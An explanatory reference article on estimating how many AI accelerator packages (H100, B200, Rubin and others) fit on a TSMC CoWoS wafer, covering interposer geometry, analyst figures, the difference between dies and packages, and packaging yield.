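# Number of AI accelerator packages per TSMC CoWoS wafer

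## What a CoWoS wafer holds and what the conversion factor counts

The number of packages per CoWoS wafer is a conversion factor that analysts use to estimate how many AI accelerators the chip industry can make. An AI accelerator is a processor for training and running AI models, such as the H100 from the chip designer Nvidia. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) assembles most of the leading ones using a process called Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS). The process joins processor dies (single pieces of silicon) and memory side by side on a round wafer 300 mm across, which TSMC then cuts into separate units, or packages. Multiplying the number of wafers TSMC processes in a month by the number of packages per wafer gives the number of accelerators. TSMC does not publish the number of packages per wafer, which varies by product. A wafer holds fewer than 30 H100 packages, or 16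 packages of Nvidia's larger B200.

### How TSMC builds an H100

An H100 package has seven pieces of silicon on its top layer. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes a central compute die of 814 square millimetres surrounded by six sites for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. In the 80-gigabyte version, five sites hold working 16-gigabyte stacks and the sixth holds a dummy for structural support. All seven pieces sit on the interposer, a thin layer of wiring that carries signals between them. Each memory stack has a connection 1,024 bits wide, sixteen times the width of ordinary DDR5 memory. Neither a circuit board nor the package's base (the substrate) has room for so many short wires.

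The order of the manufacturing steps matters for counting packages per wafer. According to *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), TSMC starts with a blank silicon wafer, etches holes partway through it, fills them with copper and lays several layers of wiring on top. The wafer is now a grid of identical interposers, still joined together and without transistors. Machines place pretested compute dies and memory stacks on each interposer, and an oven melts the solder that attaches them. TSMC fills the gaps with resin, moulds over the dies, turns the wafer over and grinds the back until the interposer is about 100 micrometres thick and the copper is exposed. It cuts the wafer apart only after adding solder bumps to the back, then mounts each piece on a substrate.

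TSMC attaches the dies before cutting the wafer into individual interposers. That is why the industry quotes CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, and why the area of one interposer determines how many packages a wafer yields.

These steps are for CoWoS-S, the original variant, in which the whole interposer is silicon. According to TSMC's *CoWoS®* page, production of CoWoS-S began in 2012. CoWoS-R, in volume production since 2023, replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. CoWoS-L, in volume production since 2024, uses a moulded interposer with small silicon bridges embedded where the wiring has to be densest. TSMC recommends R or L for interposers above roughly 2,700 square millimetres. Patel and colleagues attribute the move away from a single silicon sheet to the fact that thin silicon cracks more easily as it gets larger.

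Most accelerators of the H100's generation use CoWoS-S. A January 2024 Tom's Hardware article by Anton Shilov lists Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200 among them. AMD first designed its MI300 for CoWoS-R, and Patel and colleagues believe that warping and heat problems made it switch to CoWoS-S. Nvidia's B200 uses CoWoS-L. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a package taken from a Supermicro server, with two compute dies and eight HBM stacks on Nvidia's first bridge-based interposer. Broadcom also chose CoWoS-L for its custom-accelerator platform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom unveils gigantic 3.5D XDSiP platform for AI XPUs*. A capacity figure for "CoWoS" as a whole therefore combines wafers with quite different contents.

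### The basic formula

The conversion itself is one line:

working packages = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Packages per wafer is the number of package positions on a wafer before any losses. Packaging yield is the share of packages started that come out working. At 16 packages per wafer and an illustrative yield of 90%, 1,000 wafers of B200s produce 14,400 working packages. The conversion applies only to wafers that carry the product in question. Networking chips and reprogrammable chips also use CoWoS, so multiplying TSMC's total capacity by the H100's packages per wafer overstates H100 output even when both numbers are right.

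Counting accelerators at the packaging stage works well only when packaging limits supply, as it did in 2023. TSMC had spare capacity for making processors. Patel and colleagues put the utilisation of its N5 manufacturing lines, which also make the H100, at under 70%, because demand for PC and phone chips had collapsed. Nvidia ordered H100 wafers well before it needed them, and TSMC held them almost finished until the packaging lines had room. A count of processor wafers that summer would therefore have included a stockpile waiting to be packaged.

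CoWoS had no such slack. AI chips already made up most of the demand for it, so no slump in another market freed up capacity. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a customer had just phoned to ask for a big increase in packaging, especially CoWoS. By late July, Patel and colleagues were calling CoWoS the "primary limiting factor" and expected GPU shortages to last through the second quarter of 2024. Memory was also tight, and if HBM runs out first, the formula gives only an upper limit on output.

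### Two wafers with the same diameter

"Wafer" can mean two different things here, both 300 mm across: a processor wafer, on which TSMC prints compute dies, and a CoWoS wafer, on which it assembles packages. The two can be on different continents. When Nvidia celebrated its first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's Arizona plant in October 2025, the electronics trade site I-Connect007 noted that the chips would still travel to Taiwan for packaging.

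A compute-die wafer holds more than twice as many H100 dies as a CoWoS wafer holds H100 packages. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, 87 times that of an 814-square-millimetre die. Because rectangular dies cannot fill a circle, only about 63 whole dies fit after a standard allowance for the edge, before defects. A CoWoS wafer holds fewer than 30 H100 packages because each interposer has to run under the memory as well as the compute die.

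A widely repeated estimate from early 2024 appears to have confused the number of H100 dies on a processor wafer with the number of packages on a packaging wafer. The Taiwanese news site money.UDN.com had reported that Intel would package 5,000 wafers a month for Nvidia, using its own Foveros process in place of CoWoS. On 31 January, Shilov wrote in Tom's Hardware that this would equal 300,000 H100s a month, or 60 per wafer, assuming perfect yield. He called this a back-of-the-napkin calculation and did not show his working, but 60 is close to the number of H100 dies on a processor wafer. Even with perfect yield, fewer than 30 packages fit on a packaging wafer, so 5,000 wafers would give fewer than 150,000 H100s a month.

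Other figures from the period also fit 28 packages per wafer better than 60. Shilov's article reports that TSMC was making up to 8,000 CoWoS wafers a month in mid-2023 and that Nvidia took most of them. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to increase shipments to more than 400,000 H100s a quarter, or about 133,000 a month. At 60 packages per wafer, that would have required about 2,200 wafers a month, little more than a quarter of TSMC's capacity. The requirement rises to about 4,800 wafers at 28 packages each, or 60% of capacity, which is consistent with Nvidia taking most of the output. The comparison is rough because it sets a planned shipping rate against capacity at one moment, but a factor of 60 is hard to reconcile with these figures.

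Other outlets repeated the estimate anyway. Techzine's *300,000 extra Nvidia chips per month thanks to Intel deal* put the figure in its headline and credited Tom's Hardware. The headline of Wccftech's *Intel Might Get NVIDIA As A Foundry Customer Soon* referred to the packaging wafers as "H100 wafers", although its text calls them packaging wafers. Readers can't tell from such a phrase which kind of wafer the writer means. The safest check is to divide the number of chips by the number of wafers and see whether the result is closer to 60 or 30.

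### Dies, packages and boards

The other difficulty is what to call one unit of output. This hardly matters for the H100, because each package holds one compute die and everyone calls it one GPU, although the H100 NVL is a single product with two packages. A Blackwell B200, however, has two compute dies in one package, and Nvidia mounts several packages on a board with a CPU. "GPU" can therefore mean the die or the package, and "superchip" usually means the board.

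The CoWoS formula counts packages. Nvidia's public figures for 2025 sometimes do and sometimes do not.

At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2025, chief executive Jensen Huang said a Blackwell chip is really two GPUs: "We call that one chip a GPU. And that was wrong" (Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*). He said Nvidia would count each die as a GPU starting with the next generation, Rubin, but would leave the Blackwell names alone. The research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out that the first Rubin rack would therefore be named NVL144 while holding 72 packages, the same number as the Blackwell rack named NVL72.

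Huang was already counting dies for Blackwell, though, when he compared purchases by the four largest American cloud companies in the same speech. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) reports that they had bought 1.3 million GPUs of the Hopper generation (the H100's) in 2024, and already 1.8 million Blackwell packages, containing 3.6 million dies, in 2025. Purchases therefore grew by about 40% if counted in packages but nearly tripled if counted in dies. Forrester's *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (2025) gave the number as nearly 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs, and anyone who took those for packages would have doubled the total.

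Two months later Nvidia was counting packages again. In NVIDIA's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief equated 1,000 NVL72 racks with 72,000 Blackwell GPUs, so "GPU" there means a package. The call is less reliable on volume. According to the call, large cloud companies were each installing nearly 72,000 GPUs a week, but four companies at that pace would take 3.7 million packages in a quarter, more than Nvidia seems to have shipped in total by October.

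The October figures are the most likely to mislead. Huang said in Washington that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwells and expected 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs through 2026, excluding China, compared with 4 million Hoppers over that generation's whole life. The transcript, *NVIDIA at GTC October*, shows that just before giving the 20 million figure, he explained that each Blackwell has two GPUs in one large package. The 20 million are therefore dies, in about 10 million packages. His spoken "6 million of the Blackwells" is more ambiguous, but CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) indicates that Nvidia's slide listed both numbers as GPUs, so the 6 million probably means 3 million packages. The CRN article repeats both totals without mentioning dies or packages.

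| Nvidia statement, 2025 | Figure as given | Packages | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: bought by four cloud companies | 1.8 million packages, 3.6 million dies | 1.8 million | 3.6 million |
| May: 1,000 NVL72 racks | 72,000 GPUs | 72,000 | 144,000 |
| October: Blackwell shipped so far | 6 million GPUs | 3 million (probable) | 6 million (probable) |
| October: Blackwell and Rubin through 2026 | 20 million GPUs | 10 million | 20 million |

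Mistaking dies for packages also doubles the wafer estimate. A film that Nvidia showed at the Computex trade fair in May 2025 described an interposer wafer with 32 Blackwell dies and 128 HBM stacks, according to the transcript *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025). Each package has two dies and eight stacks, so a wafer holds 16 packages. The 6 million dies make 3 million packages, which need 187,500 wafers before losses. Treating the 6 million as packages gives 375,000 wafers. Dividing 6 million dies by 32 dies per wafer also gives 187,500, so either unit works as long as the total and the per-wafer figure both use it.

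Boards add another layer to the count. TrendForce (2025), covering the October event, described the Vera Rubin superchip as one Vera processor and two Rubin GPUs. Huang, on the same stage, described a tray with two Vera processors and "four Rubin packages, or eight Rubin GPUs". The two descriptions agree only if TrendForce counts each package as one GPU, in which case a superchip has two packages and four dies.

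The naming has since changed again. By March 2026, sources such as TechRepublic's *Nvidia GTC 2026 Live Blog* (2026) were calling the Rubin rack the Vera Rubin NVL72, where 72 is again the number of packages. The factor of two is also specific to these products, since Huang announced four dies per package for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027.

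## Calculating how many packages fit on a wafer

The number of packages on a wafer depends on how many rectangles with the length and width of one interposer fit inside the circle. Nvidia does not publish interposer dimensions, so analysts usually estimate them from the sizes of the dies on top, which are easier to find.

### Estimating the size of the interposer

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much packaging capacity each chip designer uses, calculates the dimensions of each accelerator's interposer by laying out its compute dies and memory stacks. It allows 11 × 11 mm for each HBM stack. The H100 has one 814 mm² die and six memory sites of 121 mm² each, for a total of 1,540 mm². The six sites include a dummy stack, which takes up as much room as a working one.

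The real interposer has to be larger than 1,540 square millimetres because there are gaps between the dies and a margin around them. *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*, by Hou, Lee and colleagues at TSMC, sets the margin by drawing a rectangle around the top dies and adding 1 mm on each side. That rule is for a much larger experimental design, so it is only a guide for the H100. A compute die 25.5 mm wide with a column of memory on either side is 47.5 mm wide in total, and a column of three memory stacks is 33 mm long. With the margin and half a millimetre for gaps, the interposer measures about 50 × 35 mm, or 1,750 square millimetres.

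The sizes of two known interposers suggest that this is about right. Nvidia's A100, which also has one GPU and six memory sites, uses a silicon interposer of about 1,600 square millimetres, according to Vardaman's *Trends and Infrastructure for AI* (2025). Casas's *TSMC Unveils World's Largest CoWoS Interposer* describes one of about 1,700 square millimetres that TSMC developed with Broadcom for up to six memory stacks. Exact measurements are sold commercially, in teardowns such as Yole Group's *Nvidia H100 Tensor Core GPU*, which covers the interposer. A round 1,700 square millimetres is a reasonable working figure.

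The same method works for the B200, whose two compute dies are each close to the largest size a lithography tool can print. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package* (Hu, Liang et al.) gives that limit as 25.52 × 32.52 mm. If the two dies meet along their long edges, with four memory stacks down each side, the interposer is roughly 57 × 53 mm, or 3,020 mm². *TSMC Readies 8x Reticle Super Carrier Interposer For Next-Gen Chips* (Shilov, 2024) puts the B200 near TSMC's then-maximum of 2,831 mm².

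Many sources give interposer sizes only in reticles, the largest area a lithography tool can expose at once, but they use different values for that area. Shilov's figure of 2,831 mm² is 3.3 reticles of 858 mm², the full 26 × 33 mm exposure field. TSMC's 2024 annual report uses about 830 mm² per reticle, which gives roughly 2,740 mm² for the same interposer. At this size, the difference of about 3% is enough to change the count by one package.

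Using the size of the finished package is a worse mistake, because only the interposer takes up space on the CoWoS wafer. TSMC attaches the substrate after cutting the wafer. Hu and colleagues mounted a 43 × 58 mm test interposer on a 70 × 76 mm substrate, which has more than twice the area. Vardaman lists the same dimensions, 70 × 76 mm, for Blackwell.

### Fitting rectangles into a circle

The outermost few millimetres of a wafer are unusable. With an edge loss of 3 mm, the figure Epoch AI uses for processor wafers, the usable circle is 294 mm across. The interposers have to line up in rows and columns because the saw cuts straight across the wafer.

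Take a square interposer of 1,700 square millimetres, which is 41.2 mm on a side, and place one exactly at the wafer's centre. The rows then fill up as follows:

- The middle row extends 20.6 mm above and below the centre. The circle is 291 mm wide at that height, enough for seven interposers (289 mm).
- The rows on either side of it reach 61.8 mm from the centre, where the circle is 267 mm wide. Six would fit if the row could slide sideways, but the columns have to line up with the middle row, so only five do.
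- The next rows out reach 103 mm from the centre. The width there is 210 mm, and five fit with 4 mm to spare.
- The outermost rows reach 144 mm, where the circle is only 56 mm wide, so each holds one.

From top to bottom, the rows hold 1, 5, 5, 7, 5, 5 and 1 interposers, for a total of 29. If the grid is shifted so that the wafer's centre falls on a corner where four interposers meet, only 24 fit, so the calculation has to try several positions and keep the highest count.

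The counts below come from repeating this calculation for larger squares, not from TSMC. The areas of 2,831 and 4,719 square millimetres are the interposer limits Shilov gives for successive generations of CoWoS. The largest square corresponds to the 9.5-reticle size that TSMC aims to mass-produce by 2027, according to TrendForce's *Wafer-Level Packaging Showdown* (2025).

| Interposer area (mm²) | Reticles of 858 mm² | Rows | Packages per wafer, grid | Packages per wafer, formula |
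|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 2 | 1, 5, 5, 7, 5, 5, 1 | 29 | 25 |
| 2,831 | 3.3 | 3, 5, 5, 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 4,719 | 5.5 | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 8,151 | 9.5 | 1, 3, 1 | 5 | 1 |

Larger packages also cover less of the wafer. Packages of 1,700 square millimetres cover 70% of it, while those of 8,151 square millimetres cover 58%.

### Why the usual formula gives too few

The last column of the table comes from a shortcut that engineers use for ordinary chips, where d is the wafer's diameter (300 mm) and S is the area of one die:

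dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4S) − πd/√(2S)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second subtracts an allowance for dies that the wafer's edge cuts off. This formula gives the 63 H100 compute dies per processor wafer. It works well enough at that die size, giving a count about 8% below the 69 positions in a grid of square 814 mm² dies.

For large interposers, the second term is far too big. It subtracts the area of a strip around the wafer's edge, calculated as the full circumference times about 0.7 of an interposer's side. For an interposer 90 mm on a side, the strip is 64 mm wide, and 64 mm times the circumference of 942 mm is about 60,000 square millimetres, or 85% of the wafer. The strip's true area is nearer 47,000 square millimetres, because its inner edge is much shorter than the circumference. The formula also ignores that the grid can be shifted to wherever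 it fits best, which matters more when there are only a few packages to place.

The formula's error is fivefold at 9.5 reticles, but it is already serious for products on sale. Vardaman gives the interposer of AMD's MI300 as about 60 × 50 mm. Sixteen of these fit on a wafer in a grid, in rows of 2, 4, 4, 4 and 2. The formula gives 11, which underestimates MI300 output per wafer by almost a third.

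### How much the inputs matter

The largest source of error is usually the interposer's area. Taking the H100's interposer to be 2,500 square millimetres instead of 1,700 gives 21 packages per wafer instead of 29. Small errors can matter too, because the count can change by several packages at once. A wafer fits 32 square interposers of 1,600 square millimetres, three more than at 1,700.

Package shape also affects how many fit on a wafer, even when the area is the same. The MI300's 60 × 50 mm rectangle fits 16 times, while a square of the same area (3,000 square millimetres) fits only 14 times. Where both dimensions are available, using them is better than assuming a square.

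| Interposer | Approximate size | Basis for the size | Packages per wafer, grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 1,600 mm², taken as square | Vardaman | 32 |
| Nvidia H100 | 50 × 35 mm | Die layout | 28 |
| TSMC test interposer | 43 × 58 mm | Hu and colleagues | 20 |
| AMD MI300 | 60 × 50 mm | Vardaman | 16 |
| Nvidia B200 | 57 × 53 mm | Die layout | 16 |

The B200 row matches the 16 packages per wafer in Nvidia's Computex film. The H100 count of 28 is less certain, because a 29th package would fit if the estimated width were half a millimetre smaller. Epoch AI accounts for this kind of uncertainty by giving packages per wafer as a range.

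The public evidence is thinner for Nvidia's Rubin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's unannounced R100 AI GPUs reportedly coming in late 2025* reports that analyst Ming-Chi Kuo forecast an interposer of about four reticles, before Nvidia had settled the design. A wafer fits 12 square interposers of that size. Hou and colleagues give 65 mm as the long side of a four-reticle interposer, and a wafer fits 14 rectangular ones measuring 65 × 51 mm. Without published measurements, any count from 12 to 14 is plausible for Rubin.

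Rubin Ultra shows how package size can affect a product's design. Vardaman expected it to use a 5.5-reticle interposer with 12 memory stacks, which would give nine packages per wafer. Nvidia had announced four compute dies per package. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relays a Taiwanese press report that such a package would need 7.5 to 8 reticles, lowering yield and raising cost, and that the design was returning to two dies. A wafer holds six packages at 7.5 reticles and five at 8.

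### What lowers the count in practice

The grid gives the most packages the geometry allows, and edge loss is one reason to expect fewer. Epoch AI gives no edge-loss figure for CoWoS wafers, so the 3 mm used here is an assumption. If the true loss were 5 mm, the count for the 1,700-square-millimetre square would fall from 29 to 28. The count for the 2,500-square-millimetre square would fall from 21 to 17, because its corners come within about a millimetre of the 3 mm line. The 43 × 58 mm test interposer has more room at the edge, so its count would stay at 20.

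Silicon interposers are also too big to print in a single exposure, so TSMC exposes several masks side by side and stitches the patterns together. Hu and colleagues report that four masks cover about 2,500 square millimetres, and that covering a larger area slows production badly and makes errors at the seams hard to control. A larger piece of silicon is also more likely to contain a defect. Stitching doesn't change how many interposers fit on a wafer, but it reduces how many are usable. CoWoS-L avoids this problem because its silicon bridges are small and TSMC uses only those that have passed testing.

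Hu and colleagues also warn that the number of interposers per wafer falls sharply once they are larger than three reticles. The grid calculation also shows a sharp fall, from 21 square interposers to 13 at best, when the area of each grows by a third, from 2,500 to 3,320 square millimetres.

Warping becomes a problem as the interposer gets longer, because silicon and the organic substrate expand by different amounts when heated. According to Hou and colleagues, die-attach machines can handle the 65 mm side of a four-reticle interposer. At five or six reticles, the long side reaches 75 to 85 mm, and attaching the module to its substrate becomes the bottleneck. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lightmatter interposer, which it estimates at 2,100 square millimetres, that warped by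 about 59 micrometres at soldering temperature, enough to spoil the joints. Lightmatter held the substrate flat with a magnetic fixture and reported an electrical assembly yield above 95%, so warping is manageable at that size with extra equipment.

### Rectangular panels

Ahmad and colleagues point out that the wafer's round shape limits both package size and how much of the area is used. TSMC's answer is Chip-on-Panel-on-Substrate (CoPoS), which replaces the wafer with a rectangular panel. *TSMC's 310mm push threatens Samsung's PLP lead* (Wang, 2026) reports growing activity in Taiwan around a 310 × 310 mm format.

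Such a panel has 36% more area than a 300 mm wafer, but the number of packages rises by more than 36% because square interposers leave less unused space on a square panel than on a round wafer. With the same 3 mm edge loss, the four interposers in the first table would fit 49, 25, 16 and 9 times on the panel, compared with 29, 16, 9 and 5 times on a wafer, a gain of 56% to 80%.

Panels are not yet in production for these products, and forecasts of when they will be differ by about two years. Chen's *Global suppliers race accelerates* reported in June 2026 that the first demonstration tools were in place at VisEra, a TSMC subsidiary. TrendForce's analysts expect pilot production in 2027, according to TechNews' *台積電加速布局 CoPoS，台灣面板廠及相關材料、設備商藉 FOPLP 卡位玻璃基板先機* (2026). Kuo expects mass production in the second half of 2028, for packages above nine reticles, according to Zafar's *NVIDIA's Feynman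 AI Chip Poised to Break the CoWoS Size Barrier*. DIGITIMES's *TGV still faces technical barriers; CoPoS commercialization not likely until 2030* (2026) gives a later date in its title.

According to Shilov (2026), in *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*, TSMC expects to keep using CoWoS for the largest processors rather than replace it with panels soon, and can scale its wafer-level technology to 58 large dies in one package. At about 830 square millimetres each, 58 dies would cover two-thirds of a wafer, so each wafer would yield one package.

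## Choosing a published figure for each accelerator and allowing for yield

The fullest public list of packages per wafer is in *AI Supply Chain* (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a Morgan Stanley client note dated 7 May that estimates "chips per CoWoS wafer" for a dozen accelerators. The note circulates publicly as a reposted copy. Chan and colleagues draw on checks with Asian suppliers but do not explain how they reached each count.

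Few other sources publish a number. The only figure from a chip designer comes from Nvidia's Computex film, and it covers only Blackwell. Huanqiu's *瑞银报告:英伟达 2026 年 CoWoS 晶圆需求同比涨 40%* reported a forecast by the bank UBS that Nvidia would need 678,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and produce more than 7.4 million GPUs, which implies about 11 GPUs per wafer across its whole range. Two much lower figures come from TrendForce's *TSMC Advances Panel-Level Packaging, CoPoS Pilot Line Reportedly Set for June Completion* (2026) and a blog article, Live in the Future's *TSMC Makes 3.65 Million AI Chip Modules a Year*. SemiAnalysis offers its unit model only to subscribers.

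| Accelerator | Packages per wafer | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 27 | Chan and colleagues | May 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 16 | Nvidia's Computex film | May 2025 |
| Nvidia B300 | 14 | Chan and colleagues | May 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin R200 | 8 | Chan and colleagues | May 2026 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 7, or as few as 4 | TrendForce | April 2026 |
| Nvidia, all products | about 11 (implied) | UBS, via Huanqiu | October 2025 |
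| AMD MI300, MI350 | 12 | Chan and colleagues | May 2026 |
| AMD MI400 | 10 | Chan and colleagues | May 2026 |
| Google TPU v7p | 16 | Chan and colleagues | May 2026 |
| Google TPU v8i | 12 | Chan and colleagues | May 2026 |
| Google TPU v8t | 20 | Chan and colleagues | May 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 17 | Chan and colleagues | May 2026 |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | 29 | Chan and colleagues | May 2026 |
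| Microsoft Maia 300 | 11 | Chan and colleagues | May 2026 |
| CoWoS-S products such as the H200 | 4–5 | Live in the Future | undated |
| CoWoS-L products such as Blackwell | 2–3 | Live in the Future | undated |

The list doesn't include the H100, but the H200's figure of 27 packages per wafer should work for it. TechSearch International (2025) describes the H200 as a reticle-size GPU with six memory stacks on CoWoS-S, and the H100 has the same layout.

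Epoch AI's simulation samples the number of packages per wafer thousands of times from ranges that Epoch set itself. Epoch's *FAQ* describes the inputs as estimates from public specifications and analyst reports, so Epoch's counts may not be fully independent of the banks' figures.

The last two rows of the table are wrong by a factor of about six. Eight of the B200's whole substrates, at 70 × 76 mm each, would fit on a wafer, and the interposer is much smaller. Nvidia had shipped about 3 million Blackwell packages by October 2025. At three per wafer, those would have needed a million wafers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia used a total of 625,000 in 2024 and 2025.

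### Why the credible figures disagree

Most of Morgan Stanley's figures for packages per wafer are lower than those from the grid calculation. Morgan Stanley gives 27 for the H200, against 28 from the grid; 14 for the B300, against 16 for the B200; and 12 for the MI300, against 16.

One possible reason is that Morgan Stanley has already deducted yield. Chan and colleagues calculate shipments by multiplying wafers by chips per wafer, with no separate step for losses. For example, they convert 390,000 wafers of B300s, at 14 per wafer, into 5.46 million units. Either they assume that every package works, or the figure of 14 already allows for failures.

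The analysts' figures for processor wafers suggest that their packaging figures may already allow for yield losses. They estimate that those 5.46 million B300s, with two compute dies each, need 433,000 processor wafers. That is about 25 dies per wafer, although roughly 60 of that size fit, so the analysts must have allowed for losses on processor wafers without showing a yield.

Yield can't explain every gap, though. A 4% loss would be normal for the H200 and 12% is believable for the B300, but 25% isn't believable for the MI300, which uses the mature CoWoS-S process. Morgan Stanley may assume a less efficient layout or an interposer larger than the 60 × 50 mm that Vardaman gives. Its figure of 12 may also come from the standard dies-per-wafer formula, which gives 11 for a 60 × 50 mm interposer. For MI300 output, a range of 12 to 15 working packages per wafer is safer than either number alone.

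The right figure also depends on the product version. The B200 and B300 both have two large compute dies and eight memory stacks, but Nvidia's figure of 16 packages per wafer is for the Blackwell wafer it showed in 2025, while Morgan Stanley's figure of 14 is for the B300 in 2026. A slightly larger interposer could explain the difference without any loss of yield. Google's TPU v8 is two products. Chan and colleagues list the v8i with eight memory stacks and 12 packages per wafer, and the v8t with six stacks and 20 packages per wafer.

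The TPU v7p has about 2,370 mm² of silicon and the v8t about 2,330 mm², counting the compute dies and allowing 121 mm² for each memory stack, yet Morgan Stanley gives 16 and 20 packages per wafer. This difference is possible because the count falls abruptly past about 2,500 mm². Only one source gives figures for the custom chips, so an allowance of two or three packages either way seems prudent.

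The UBS forecast is a useful check on Morgan Stanley's overall number of packages per wafer. Dividing Morgan Stanley's 2026 total of Nvidia GPUs by all of Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, including those for CPUs and networking chips, gives about 11, as the UBS forecast does. The banks agree on this ratio even though their wafer forecasts are far apart. Their agreement doesn't confirm the figure for any one product, because a low Rubin count and a high Blackwell count could produce the same average.

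### Does a wafer hold only four Rubins?

The claim comes from a report in Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, which TrendForce summarised on 13 April 2026. The report gave Rubin, at 5.5 reticles, as an example of growing chip sizes and put the capacity of a wafer at "just 7, or in some cases as few as 4" units. Live in the Future then repeated only the figure of four and applied it to Rubin.

Four packages per wafer is too low for an interposer of 5.5 reticles, because four such interposers would cover only 27% of the wafer. In the grid calculation, nine fit if they are square, and eight fit if the long side is 80 mm. The count falls to four only when a square package is at least 93 mm on a side, or about ten reticles. Li (2026), in *Chips*, reported that TSMC announced mass production at 5.5 reticles in August 2026, so a ten-reticle Rubin that year is not credible.

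The figure of four may come from mistakenly using the size of the finished package's substrate instead of the interposer's. 3DTested's *TSMC mulls massive 1,000W-class multi-chiplet processors* gives the substrate for a 5.5-reticle interposer as 100 × 100 mm, and exactly four squares of that size fit on a wafer.

It could also refer to the abandoned four-die version of Rubin Ultra, which TrendForce put at 7.5 to 8 reticles. Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026) describes a version of up to 9 reticles, with two input/output dies and eight to ten memory stacks. A wafer has five or six positions at those sizes, so four working packages would be plausible after losses. The substrate explanation fits the number better, but the reporting confirms neither.

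Seven is much easier to defend. Eight or nine positions per wafer would yield seven good packages after allowing for failures, and seven is close to Morgan Stanley's eight.

It is uncertain whether Rubin's interposer measures 5.5 reticles. Kuo's early forecast of about four reticles would allow 12 to 14 packages per wafer. Chan and colleagues list the same compute-die size and number of memory stacks for Rubin as for the B300, which makes a drop from 14 packages to eight hard to explain. They also list ten packages per wafer for AMD's MI400, even though it has 12 memory stacks to Rubin's eight. Input/output dies, which they do not list, would explain part of Rubin's lower count. Larger memory stacks or a cautious allowance for a new product's yield could explain more of it.

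Eight packages per wafer is still the best published figure for Rubin in 2026. An estimate that uses it should also show the result at 12, because using 12 raises estimated Rubin output by half.

### Packaging yield

Yield depends on the CoWoS variant and the year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts CoWoS-S yield at 95–99%, so yield barely changes the count for the H100 and H200, which use CoWoS-S. At 95%, a wafer with 28 positions still gives between 26 and 27 working packages.

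CoWoS-L had more trouble with yield at first. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia's B100, the first Blackwell design, to be the first major high-volume product to use it, so TSMC had little production experience with the process. Epoch AI says that a change of mask, the template that a lithography tool uses to print a layer of a chip, had resolved the yield problem by late 2024. Yields improved further through 2025, but Epoch AI still models them as lower than CoWoS-S yields because CoWoS-L is newer and more complex.

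In its separate estimate of the B200's manufacturing cost, Epoch AI assumed a packaging yield between 65% and 95%, which would give 10 to 15 working packages from a wafer with 16 positions. The wide range reflects how uncertain yield is in the early period. Both limits are modelling assumptions, and no one outside TSMC and its customers seems to have measured the true value.

One reason to expect TSMC and Nvidia to fix a low yield quickly is that each failed package also wastes expensive compute dies and memory. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that such losses add about $1,000 to the cost of each working B200, nearly as much as the $1,100 for packaging. With memory at $2,900 and compute dies at a little under $1,000, that loss corresponds to a yield of about 80%.

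By May 2026 the reported yield was much higher. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026), which covered TSMC's technology forum in Hsinchu, gives a single figure for CoWoS, though yields may differ between the mature variant and the newer one. If a 98% yield holds for Blackwell, 16 positions give 15.7 working packages, well above Morgan Stanley's 14. In that case the 14 is either conservative or reflects a larger interposer.

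Reasonable yield assumptions for Blackwell are Epoch AI's full range for 2024, about 90% for 2025 and 95–98% for 2026. The 2025 and 2026 figures are judgements, not published values. TSMC's yield also isn't evidence of the yield on its competitors' lines. Chan and colleagues assign 75,000 of Nvidia's CoWoS-S wafers in 2026 to the packaging company Amkor, the same number they allot to the H200.

### Deducting yield only once

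A count of positions on the wafer needs a yield deduction, which a count of working packages already includes. Nvidia's 16 is clearly a count of positions, because the film described what was on the wafer. Morgan Stanley's figures give shipments directly, so the simplest policy is to treat them as counts of working packages and make no further deduction.

Deducting yield twice does little harm when yields are high and a great deal when they are low:

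| Packaging yield | Working packages from 16 positions | Result if yield is deducted twice | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 15.7 | 15.4 | 2% |
| 90% | 14.4 | 13.0 | 10% |
| 80% | 12.8 | 10.2 | 20% |
| 65% | 10.4 | 6.8 | 35% |

Deducting yield a second time lowers the chip estimate by a fraction equal to one minus the yield. If an analyst instead starts from chips and calculates the wafers needed, the second deduction raises the wafer estimate, by 25% at a yield of 80%.

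Epoch AI's B200 cost model avoids counting yield losses twice. It estimates the packaging cost per unit by dividing TSMC's packaging revenue by the number of good packages shipped. That revenue already includes the cost of failed packages, so Epoch AI does not adjust the packaging cost for yield. It does adjust the cost of the memory and compute dies, because their prices do not include the dies lost in failed packages.

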